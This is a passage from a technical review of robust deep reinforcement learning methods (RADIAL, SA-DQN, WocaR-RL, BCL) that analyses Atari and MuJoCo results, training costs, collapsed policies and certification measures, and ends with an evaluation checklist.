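RADIAL can use any differentiable bounds. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL-DQN with IBP and with the tighter CROWN-IBP, and tested the agents with PGD attacks.

| Game | Bounds | No attack | 1/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | IBP | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | IBP | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 34.0 | 34.0 | 25.8 |
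| BankHeist | IBP | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 1,338 | 1,338 | 1,329 |
| RoadRunner | IBP | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 35,240 | 34,160 | 18,315 |

The BankHeist scores in the last column probably come from a smaller attack. In the paper's main results, the same IBP agent scores 1,348 at 3/255 and 1,183 at 5/255.

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, CROWN-IBP needs more computation than IBP and brings no clear benefit in any of the four games, so these results give no reason to prefer it. In RoadRunner it scores over 9,000 points lower, a gap well outside the margin of error between test episodes. The tighter bounds may not be the cause, since a second training run could have come out differently and the other settings may suit IBP better.

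SA-DQN depends much more on the bounds than RADIAL does. With IBP it still learns Pong, but in BankHeist it scores 0 even without an attack. One likely reason is its fixed margin, which is much harder to prove with wide IBP intervals. RADIAL's penalty is more lenient where the predicted values are close. The success of IBP with RADIAL is therefore weak evidence that it would work with another loss.

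### Deciding when to stop

Ordinary supervised training can stop when the loss on held-out data stops falling. That signal is hard to use here because the budget changes during training, so a higher robust loss may only mean that the budget has just risen. RADIAL and WocaR-RL avoid this problem by fixing the number of steps in advance.

A fixed schedule also fixes the final budget, and RADIAL-DQN's 1/255 is small. Raising it further is risky because the IBP intervals eventually become too wide to guide training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, by Junlin Wu and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, presents BCL, a procedure for reaching larger budgets. It divides training into phases, each with a slightly larger budget than the last, and repeats a phase if the agent performs poorly at the end of it.

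### Stretching RADIAL to larger budgets

With RADIAL's overlap loss, BCL works as follows:

1. It starts from a RADIAL-DQN agent trained for a budget of 1/255 and sets the next budget to 2/255.
2. It trains the agent for another 4.5 million steps with $\kappa=0.8$.
3. It measures the natural return. If this is below a threshold, BCL goes back to the agent from the start of the phase and trains it again, up to three times in all. The thresholds are 20 in Pong, 32 in Freeway, 1,200 in BankHeist and 35,000 in RoadRunner.
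4. It passes the first agent that meets the threshold to the next phase, with the budget raised by 1/255. If none does, it passes on the one with the highest natural return.
5. It stops after two consecutive phases below the threshold, and the best agent found along the way is the result.

The test in step 3 can be run without an attack. Wu and Vorobeychik found that further RADIAL training did not tend to raise the natural return, and that when the natural return fell sharply, robustness often fell too as the network began to collapse.

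They also tried the curriculum with adversarial examples in place of bounds. For each observation, they take a single gradient step from a random starting point to look for a perturbation that makes the agent choose an action of low predicted value. This can miss the worst perturbation, but it avoids widening intervals. The table compares both kinds of BCL with the original RADIAL-DQN agent and with a plain curriculum that never repeats a phase. Each score under attack is the lowest from four attacks, and for the trained agents the table reports the median of three complete runs.

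| Game and budgets | Agent | No attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (10, 20 and 25/255) | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | Plain curriculum, RADIAL loss | 21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | BCL, RADIAL loss | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.9 | −21.0 |
| | BCL, adversarial examples | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway (10, 15 and 20/255) | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 17.1 | 13.4 | 7.9 |
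| | Plain curriculum, RADIAL loss | 33.5 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| | BCL, RADIAL loss | 33.1 | 33.4 | 25.9 | 21.2 |
| | BCL, adversarial examples | 34.0 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 17.4 |
| BankHeist (5, 10 and 15/255) | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 582 | 0 | 0 |
| | Plain curriculum, RADIAL loss | 1,272 | 1,168 | 60 | 9 |
| | BCL, RADIAL loss | 1,226 | 1,226 | 1,224 | 229 |
| | BCL, adversarial examples | 1,286 | 1,144 | 989 | 251 |

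Repeating weak phases made a large difference in BankHeist. At 10/255, the plain curriculum scored 60 and BCL scored 1,224 with the same loss. Repeats mattered less in RoadRunner, where two of the three RADIAL runs never had to repeat a phase and the plain curriculum raised the score at 5/255 from 7,195 to 37,865.

Training on the bounds alone seems to stop working well at the largest budgets. In Pong, only the agents trained on adversarial examples still win at 20/255 and above. In BankHeist, the best agent at 15/255, which scores 962, was trained on bounds up to 13/255 and then on adversarial examples.

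Even with repeats, the outcome depends on chance. Of the three BCL runs with the RADIAL loss in Pong, one loses every point at 10/255, while another wins every point at 20/255. The high scores were also measured under particular attacks, so they are not certified returns at these budgets.

Getting from 1/255 to 13/255 in BankHeist requires 12 phases, or 54 to 162 million steps depending on the number of repeats. The original RADIAL-DQN agent needed 10.5 million steps, including its ordinary training.

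When BCL trains with adversarial examples, it can save time by skipping budgets that the agent already withstands. Wu and Vorobeychik report the number of "phases" with and without skipping, but their figures match the number of training runs. In Pong, for instance, the budget increases 22 times, with three runs each time, for a total of 66 runs.

| Game | Runs without skipping | Average runs with skipping | Reduction |
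|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 66 | 19.3 | 71% |
| Freeway | 51 | 24.0 | 53% |
| BankHeist | 60 | 41.7 | 31% |
| RoadRunner | 36 | 20.3 | 44% |

At 4.5 million steps per run, training the Pong agent takes 297 million steps without skipping and about 87 million with it. The total saving across environments is over 50%, but the saving is not that large in every environment, as the paper's conclusion implies it is. RADIAL training has no skipping version because Wu and Vorobeychik always raised its budget by 1/255 at a time.

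The ProcGen experiments used only adversarial examples because curriculum training with RADIAL did not work in Jumper. One run took 10 hours in Fruitbot and 34 in Jumper, where a single gradient step was too weak and ten were needed. A complete Jumper curriculum starting from ordinary PPO took four runs, or about 136 hours.

### Where the time goes

RADIAL adds only the computation of the bounds to each update. RADIAL-DQN updates its network once every 8 steps on 128 stored transitions, so 4.5 million robust steps involve about 560,000 updates and 72 million interval computations. On ProcGen, a RADIAL-PPO agent took about 8 hours to train and an ordinary PPO agent about 4. Since the first tenth of RADIAL's run is ordinary training, each robust step must take about 2.1 times as long as an ordinary one. The ratio is about 2 for RADIAL-A3C, whose 10 million robust steps took about 4 hours, as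 long as 20 million ordinary ones.

The choice of bounds also affects computing time. Oikarinen and colleagues report that, on the MuJoCo robots, RADIAL-PPO with IBP took about two thirds as much computing time as SA-PPO with CROWN-IBP.

WocaR-RL also has to train its additional networks and, with continuous actions, search for the worst reachable action. Liang and colleagues report that the search's 50 gradient steps take 1.68 seconds for a batch of 128 and account for 18% of total training time. These figures are consistent with searching on one batch per round of training, since the search would then take 27 minutes over the 976 rounds on Hopper, a fifth of the run.

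Learned attackers require extra steps in the environment, and computing the bounds faster doesn't remove those steps. Liang and colleagues timed five methods on the same type of graphics card, and the hours per million steps can be calculated from their figures.

| Agent | Hopper: hours | Million steps | Hours per million | Ant: hours | Million steps | Hours per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
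| SA-PPO | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 0.89 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 1.02 |
| ATLA-PPO | 5.6 | 5.0 | 1.12 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 1.28 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 5.2 | 5.0 | 1.04 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 1.23 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.15 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 1.16 |

On Hopper, WocaR-PPO takes 40% of the steps and less than half the time of the two methods with learned attackers. The figures for Walker2d and HalfCheetah are very similar. On Ant, it saves less, 25% of the steps and about 30% of the time. Almost all of the time saved comes from taking fewer steps, because a single step of WocaR-PPO takes about as long as one of ATLA-PPO. Training time matters most in simulation, where steps are easy to collect, but the number of steps would matter much more on a real robot.

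### Whether the comparisons are fair

The best-known training times are for Atari. Liang and colleagues report roughly 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 18 for WocaR-DQN, and state that all the agents trained for 6 million frames on the same hardware. But Oikarinen and colleagues had already published the same times for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, measured on their own computer, and their 17 hours of RADIAL-DQN training covered 10.5 million steps. Liang and colleagues may have taken these two figures from the earlier paper. If so, the claim that WocaR-DQN is only 5% slower than RADIAL-DQN compares runs on different machines. When Li and colleagues timed both on the same hardware, WocaR-DQN took two thirds longer.

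Comparisons of training time can also depend on whether pretraining is counted. Oikarinen and colleagues call RADIAL-DQN roughly six times faster to train than SA-DQN, although the reported times, 17 hours and 35 hours, differ only by a factor of about two. Both factors would be correct if the 17 hours consist of about 11 hours of ordinary training followed by 6 hours of robust training. The factor of six then applies to someone who already has a trained DQN agent, and the factor of two to someone starting from scratch. This split would make a robust training step faster than an ordinary one, so the two phases probably ran with different code or settings.

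The step counts on the robots are open to a similar objection. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL-PPO for about 4 million steps on Hopper, roughly twice as many as SA-PPO, so the shorter time per step doesn't shorten the whole run. On Ant, RADIAL-PPO takes longer than SA-PPO for the same number of steps, which doesn't fit the figure of two thirds. Hardware may be part of the reason. Oikarinen and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on an ordinary processor for 4.1 million steps, while Liang and colleagues needed 3.2 hours on a graphics card for about as many.

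Liang and colleagues checked whether the other methods could have stopped training earlier. They trained every method for as many steps as WocaR-PPO and attacked the agents with PA-AD again. On Hopper, PA-ATLA-PPO's return fell from 2,521 to 2,032 and RADIAL-PPO's from 1,439 to 1,036, compared with 2,579 for WocaR-PPO. On Ant, PA-ATLA-PPO's return fell from 2,986 to 1,765, while WocaR-PPO's was 3,164. These methods therefore benefited from the extra steps. The comparison would be unfair to them, though, if the shorter runs kept settings chosen for longer ones.

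The hours above exclude the search for good settings. Liang and colleagues ran a grid search for WocaR-PPO but took RADIAL-PPO's settings from the RADIAL paper. Oikarinen and colleagues chose RADIAL-DQN's learning rate, batch size and κ on Pong and kept them for the other games, which reduces tuning but may leave the other agents below their best. They estimate that all their ProcGen experiments, including early tuning and testing, took 200 to 300 GPU hours, while training one ordinary and one RADIAL agent for each of the three games would take only about 36.

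Testing also takes computation, because even a method that avoids learned attackers in training needs them to test its agents. Besides the 100 attackers of each type for the robots, Liang and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers for Atari, each for 5 million frames, nearly as many as the agents had needed.

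## Checking how the agent's behaviour has changed

An agent's score under attack can rise for different reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which. The agent may take the same route through its task as before and make fewer mistakes, or it may take a different route on which mistakes do less harm. It may also have collapsed into a crude policy that hardly depends on its observations, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

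### Steadier actions and safer routes

Suppose an ordinary agent earns a return of 10 without an attack and 2 under the strongest one. An agent that follows the same route with steadier actions might earn 10 and 7, and an agent that takes a safer route might earn 8 and 7. A collapsed agent might earn 3 in both cases. The attack does not lower its return, but that return is only slightly higher than what the ordinary agent earns under the strongest attack.

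Liang and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. For a task with two states, they plot each policy as a point, with its value from one state on the horizontal axis and its value from the other on the vertical axis. A policy's possible values under all allowed attacks fill a region, and the bottom left corner is the worst-case value. Steadier actions shrink the region, while a safer route moves that corner up and to the right. Shrinking the region doesn't necessarily raise the corner, as the collapsed agent shows.

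SA-DQN, SA-PPO, RADIAL-RL and CAR-DQN do not account for later attacks, so they push the agent towards steadier actions on whichever route has the highest clean value. The route can still change as a side effect, because a network that has to respond less sharply may be unable to carry out the original plan. For example, Wendl and colleagues' drones learned to climb more slowly. ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL do account for later attacks, so they can favour a safer route. WocaR-RL also penalises changes of action, so its agents may both take a safer route and act more steadily.

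A lower natural return may mean that the agent has switched to a safer route, since a safer route usually earns less reward. A better test is to start the ordinary agent at points along the robust agent's route and attack it there, which requires a simulator that can restore saved states. If the ordinary agent withstands attacks much better there than on its own route, the robust agent's route is itself safer.

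An agent with a steady natural return may still have little room for error. SA-PPO's Hopper agent earns 3,705 without an attack, with a standard deviation of only 2, but random noise within the budget cuts its return to 2,710 and raises the standard deviation to 801. The same noise hardly affects the RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO agents.

### What a video of a gait can show

The best-known evidence of changed behaviour is a pair of image sequences of the Walker2d robot. Liang and colleagues show a WocaR-PPO agent that lowers its body as it walks and a PA-ATLA-PPO agent that hops on one leg. They consider the low posture more intuitive and suggest that the hop may be a sign of overfitting to a particular attacker.

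Their own scores for Walker2d don't support the second suggestion, that the hopping agent overfitted to PA-AD, the attacker it trained against. If it had, it should do worse against unfamiliar attackers than against PA-AD. Instead it does worst against PA-AD, earning 2,248, compared with 3,450 under SA-RL, 3,966 under Robust Sarsa and 4,178 without an attack.

The low posture is plausibly a safer way to walk, but a few frames of one agent are weak evidence that WocaR-RL produces it. Returns vary a lot between training runs, and gaits could vary just as much. The simulator records the robot's body height and can record when each foot touches the ground, so one could compare both across all the runs, with and without the worst-case critic. If the critic causes the posture, the body should be lower in most runs with the critic than in most runs without it.

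Two Pong screenshots illustrate the state weights in WocaR-RL. Among many sampled states, the one with the highest weight has the ball close to the agent's paddle, where a wrong move loses the point. In the state with the lowest weight, the choice of action hardly affects future reward.

The screenshots show that the weight is high at sensible moments, but they don't show how a WocaR-RL agent plays, because Liang and colleagues computed the weights from an ordinary DQN agent's Q-values. One could test this by attacking a WocaR-RL agent and counting the changed actions separately in high-weight and low-weight states. If the weighting works, most of the changes should occur in low-weight states, where they do little harm.

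### Recognising a collapsed policy

An agent whose score hardly changes as the perturbation budget grows may be robust, or it may have collapsed. RADIAL-DQN scores a perfect 21 in Pong at every budget tested, so it is plainly robust there. If an agent's score is flat but well below the ordinary agent's, there is reason to suspect that it has collapsed.

Two of the suspicious cases are RADIAL-DQN agents trained with a safety margin of three quarters of the predicted gap. One scored 896 in BankHeist and the other scored 4,870 in RoadRunner, regardless of the attack.

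The stricter margin lets the output vary much less. In the two-action network, the total distance from the two predictions to the bounds that the penalty compares would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.125, half of what the default margin allows. With a margin equal to the whole gap, it would have to fall to zero, which is possible only if these outputs stop changing with the input. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained agents with no margin, and these agents did not become robust enough.

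The third case is the fully certified Freeway agent trained with RADIAL's upper-bound loss, which averaged 21.75 at every budget. Its score varied from game to game (the standard error is 0.28), so separate batches of 20 games would normally have slightly different averages. The tests probably repeated the same 20 starting conditions, and the attacks changed nothing that affected the score.

It is easy to test whether these agents ignore the screen entirely. The DQN agents have no memory and receive a single frame at a time, so if the frame had no effect on the output, the agent would have to repeat one action for the whole game.

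In Freeway, the player guides a chicken up the screen across a busy road, and can move up, move down or stay put. An agent that repeats one action can score only by always moving up. To test whether the agent does this, researchers can run a script that always moves up, using the same 20 starting conditions. If the script also averages 21.75, the agent has probably learned only to move up. If the averages differ, the agent still uses the screen in some way that the attacks could not disturb. Counting the agent's actions would answer the question faster.

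In BankHeist, the agent probably does not ignore the screen completely. The player steers a car through a maze to rob banks, and it is hard to see how holding one direction could earn 896 points. The agent more likely follows a crude rule based on large features of the screen. In RoadRunner, an agent could more plausibly score 4,870 points by repeating a single action, because much of the game consists of running along a road.

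The ProcGen results also help test whether an agent ignores the screen, because such an agent would score about the same on training levels and new ones. In Jumper, RADIAL-PPO's score hardly changes with the budget, ranging from 6.55 to 6.83 on training levels and from 3.59 to 3.93 on unseen ones. The gap of nearly three points between training and unseen levels shows that this agent does depend on what it sees.

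### Inflated Q-values

Freeway shows how unrealistic SA-DQN's fixed margin of 1 can be. Suppose that an agent scores a point every 60 steps and that $\gamma=0.99$. Even at the moment of scoring, the discounted value is only

$$1+\gamma^{60}+\gamma^{120}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99^{60}}\approx2.2.$$

A mistake that wastes one step lowers the value by about 1%, or 0.02. To lower it by a full point, a mistake would have to waste 60 steps, which is as long as a whole crossing takes. Correct Q-values therefore almost never satisfy the margin, so the penalty distorts them.

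Oikarinen and colleagues compared each predicted Q-value with the discounted reward the agent collected over the rest of the episode. In one episode of Freeway, SA-DQN's predictions were consistently too high, and its errors were larger than RADIAL-DQN's.

This fits the theory, but it comes from one episode of one game. The comparison also covers only the actions the agent took, so it cannot show whether the values of the rejected actions are too low. One could test those values by restoring a saved state, forcing a rejected action once, and letting the agent continue.

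An error that raises all Q-values equally does not affect the choice of action, but it matters when someone reads a certified bound on the network's output as a bound on reward.

### The share of certified actions

Zhang and colleagues evaluated SA-DQN partly by its action certification rate, the share of time steps where bounds prove that no allowed perturbation can change the agent's action.

A poor agent can have a high rate of certified actions, as the collapsed Freeway policy does. In Pong, RADIAL-DQN trained with the upper-bound loss has 95.0% of its actions certified but averages only 9.9 points without an attack, while the version trained with the overlap loss has 89.4% certified and wins every point. The rate also weights every step equally, although a single changed action early in an episode can lead to an entirely different trajectory. In an episode of 2,000 steps, a rate of 99.8%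 leaves four steps uncertified, and one of them could be critical to the outcome.

A low rate is just as hard to interpret. Bounds certify only 60.2% of SA-DQN's actions in RoadRunner. At the other steps, an attacker may be able to change the action, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it can't.

Certificates are useful for checking attack results. Oikarinen and colleagues report bounds that certify 100% of the SA-DQN agent's actions in Freeway at a budget of 1/255, so no attack within that budget could change its play in the games they checked. Liang and colleagues report that PA-AD at the same budget lowers SA-DQN's score from 30.0 to 20.1. These results can hardly both be true of the same network with the same inputs. Liang and colleagues may have trained their own agent or processed the frames differently, or the attack may have exceeded its budget.

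RADIAL-DQN's scores in the same game show a similar mismatch. Liang and colleagues give it a score of 16.4 under the MinBest attack at 3/255, whereas Li and colleagues measured 31.2 under MinBest at 5/255. Computing the certification rate for the exact agent under attack would show whether the attack results are possible.

### Absolute and greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues define two measures of reward, because certification rates don't measure it. The Absolute Worst-Case Reward (AWC) comes from a depth-first search through every sequence of actions that the bounds cannot rule out. It is a certified lower bound on reward when the policy and environment are deterministic, but it takes exponential time to compute.

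The Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) follows a single branch:

1. At each step, bounds on the network's outputs give the set of actions that an attacker might be able to cause.
2. The algorithm takes the action in this set with the lowest predicted Q-value on the clean observation. For A3C, it takes the one with the lowest probability.
3. It adds the reward to the total and moves on to the next state.

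GWC's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but its result is no longer a lower bound. In the two-route example, the short route has a predicted value of 9 and ends with a reward of 10 or $-10$, while the long route has a predicted value of 7.2 and ends with 8 or 6. If the bounds rule out nothing, GWC picks the long route because that route has the lower predicted value, then picks the worse action at the end, for a total of 6. The AWC is $-10$, because a patient attacker would let the agent take the short route and strike at the end. Errors in the Q-values can also make GWC inaccurate.

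GWC can also be lower than the agent's return under the strongest attack, because loose bounds may include actions that no attacker can cause. It is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on that return. In a deterministic game, however, GWC is never lower than AWC, because AWC is the minimum over all branches, including the one GWC follows.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures on the first 80 steps of Freeway, which are few enough for the full search. They checked whether a RADIAL-DQN agent was sure to score its first point in that time. At budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 (in units of 1/255), the measures agreed in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC overestimated the worst case in the other three. The certification rate followed AWC less closely than GWC did.

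This makes GWC a reasonable quick estimate for a short task with a yes-or-no outcome. How well it works over a whole game is much less clear. If it were wrong in 3 of every 40 stretches, independently of one another, it would get 25 in a row right only about one time in seven. Freeway also has few traps of the kind that fool a greedy search, since a mistake there mostly wastes time.

On full games at 1/255, the GWC is sometimes far below the score under an actual attack. SA-DQN scores 44,300 in RoadRunner under PGD but has a GWC of 0. The ordinary A3C agent wins every point in Pong under PGD but has a GWC of $-21$. In each case, the true worst case could be anywhere between the two scores. For RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner, the GWC of 45,770 is slightly higher than the natural return of 44,495. The difference is within the margin of error, but it shows that a high GWC does not prove the search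 found the worst outcome.

### What robustly trained agents remain sensitive to

All of these measures concern small, separate changes to each pixel. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested ordinary, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents on changes that don't depend on the agent, including brighter or higher-contrast screens, blur, compression artefacts, slight rotations and shifts of a pixel or two. The paper concludes that ordinary agents are more robust than adversarially trained ones.

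The main table of results doesn't support that conclusion. It covers BankHeist and Pong, with settings already known to cut ordinary agents' scores drastically. Outside the blur test, every agent loses at least 88% of its score, which leaves little room for the robust agents to do worse than the ordinary ones. The clearest difference favours robust training. With blurred frames in BankHeist, SA-DQN loses 0.3% of its score, while the ordinary and RADIAL agents lose about 98%.

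The conclusion rests instead on tests that vary the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the robustly trained policy collapse almost completely but barely affected the ordinary one. The paper's other brightness settings, such as 40 and $-275$, suggest that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, an increase of 3.1 is about 3/255 per pixel. This is three times the training budget but within the 5/255 limit of the largest PGD tests, so PGD could have brightened every pixel by that amount. If the agents in those tests are equally sensitive to brightness, their PGD scores at 5/255 are far above their worst-case scores.

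Korkmaz explains the result in terms of spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, and training against them may leave the agent more exposed to broad changes such as brightness. One conjecture is that training on interval bounds has this effect because it favours neurons with narrower intervals. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the input to a neuron that reads only one pixel changes by at most $\epsilon$, while the input to a neuron that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour can change by $2\epsilon$. Training therefore favours the single-pixel neuron, which responds fully to brightness, over the subtracting neuron, which doesn't respond when both pixels brighten equally.

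Ordinary agents are still not robust in general, because most ordinary DQN agents score almost nothing under a PGD attack of 1/255. The results show that the two kinds of agent are fragile in different ways. Oikarinen and colleagues say an important limitation of RADIAL-RL is that it covers only small pixel changes, and they suggest extending the bounds to changes in brightness and contrast.

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looks for the parts of the screen to which an agent is most sensitive. For each frame $s$, the method turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and computes the gradient

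$$g(s)=\nabla_{\tilde s}\left[-\log\pi(a^*|\tilde s)\right]_{\tilde s=s},$$

where $a^*$ is the agent's preferred action in $s$. This is the direction in which a small change to the frame lowers the probability of $a^*$ fastest. The main eigenvector of the average of $g(s)g(s)^\top$ over many frames is the direction that these gradients have most in common. It has one entry per pixel, so one can display it as an image.

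Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with SA-DQN agents on four Atari games. Robust training moved the sensitive areas to other parts of the screen and concentrated them in small, separate patches. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also varied much more from frame to frame, with sharp spikes that the ordinary agents did not have. The experiments do not include RADIAL-RL or WocaR-RL, whose different losses may leave different patterns.

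The spikes are harder to interpret than the images. The plots use standardised gradients, so they show how unevenly each agent's sensitivity is spread over time, but not which agent is more sensitive overall. Part of the unevenness could come from SA-DQN's inflated Q-values. With two actions and a softmax at temperature 1, the gradient contains the factor $1/(1+e^{d})$, where $d$ is the gap between the Q-values. The factor falls from about 0.50 at a gap of 0.02 to about 0.05 at a gap of 3, which makes the squared gradient about a hundred times smaller. An agent with large gaps in most frames and small ones in a few would therefore have spikes even if its Q-values were equally sensitive to the pixels in every frame.

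Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) and Andam and colleagues (2026) retested RADIAL and WocaR-RL agents, but they measured returns rather than behaviour. Their results therefore cannot show whether an agent failed because its actions changed too easily or because its route left no room for error.

### A checklist

1. Plot the score against the perturbation budget, starting from zero. If the line is flat and low, compare the agent with scripts that repeat a single action, and test whether it plays differently when it receives unrelated frames.
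2. Compare predicted Q-values with the returns that follow, in several games and for rejected actions as well as chosen ones.
3. Compute the certification rate for the same network and frames as the attack tests. If an attack lowers the score of an agent whose every action is certified, look for an error in the experiment.
4. Report GWC beside the natural return and the return under the strongest learned attacker, and never as a lower bound. Run AWC on short stretches to see how far the two differ.
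5. Attack the ordinary agent along the robust agent's route before crediting the route or the steadier actions.
6. Measure posture, foot contacts or similar features across all training runs before describing a learned gait.
7. Test brightness, blur and small shifts separately, raising each from zero so that the comparison doesn't begin where every agent has already failed.
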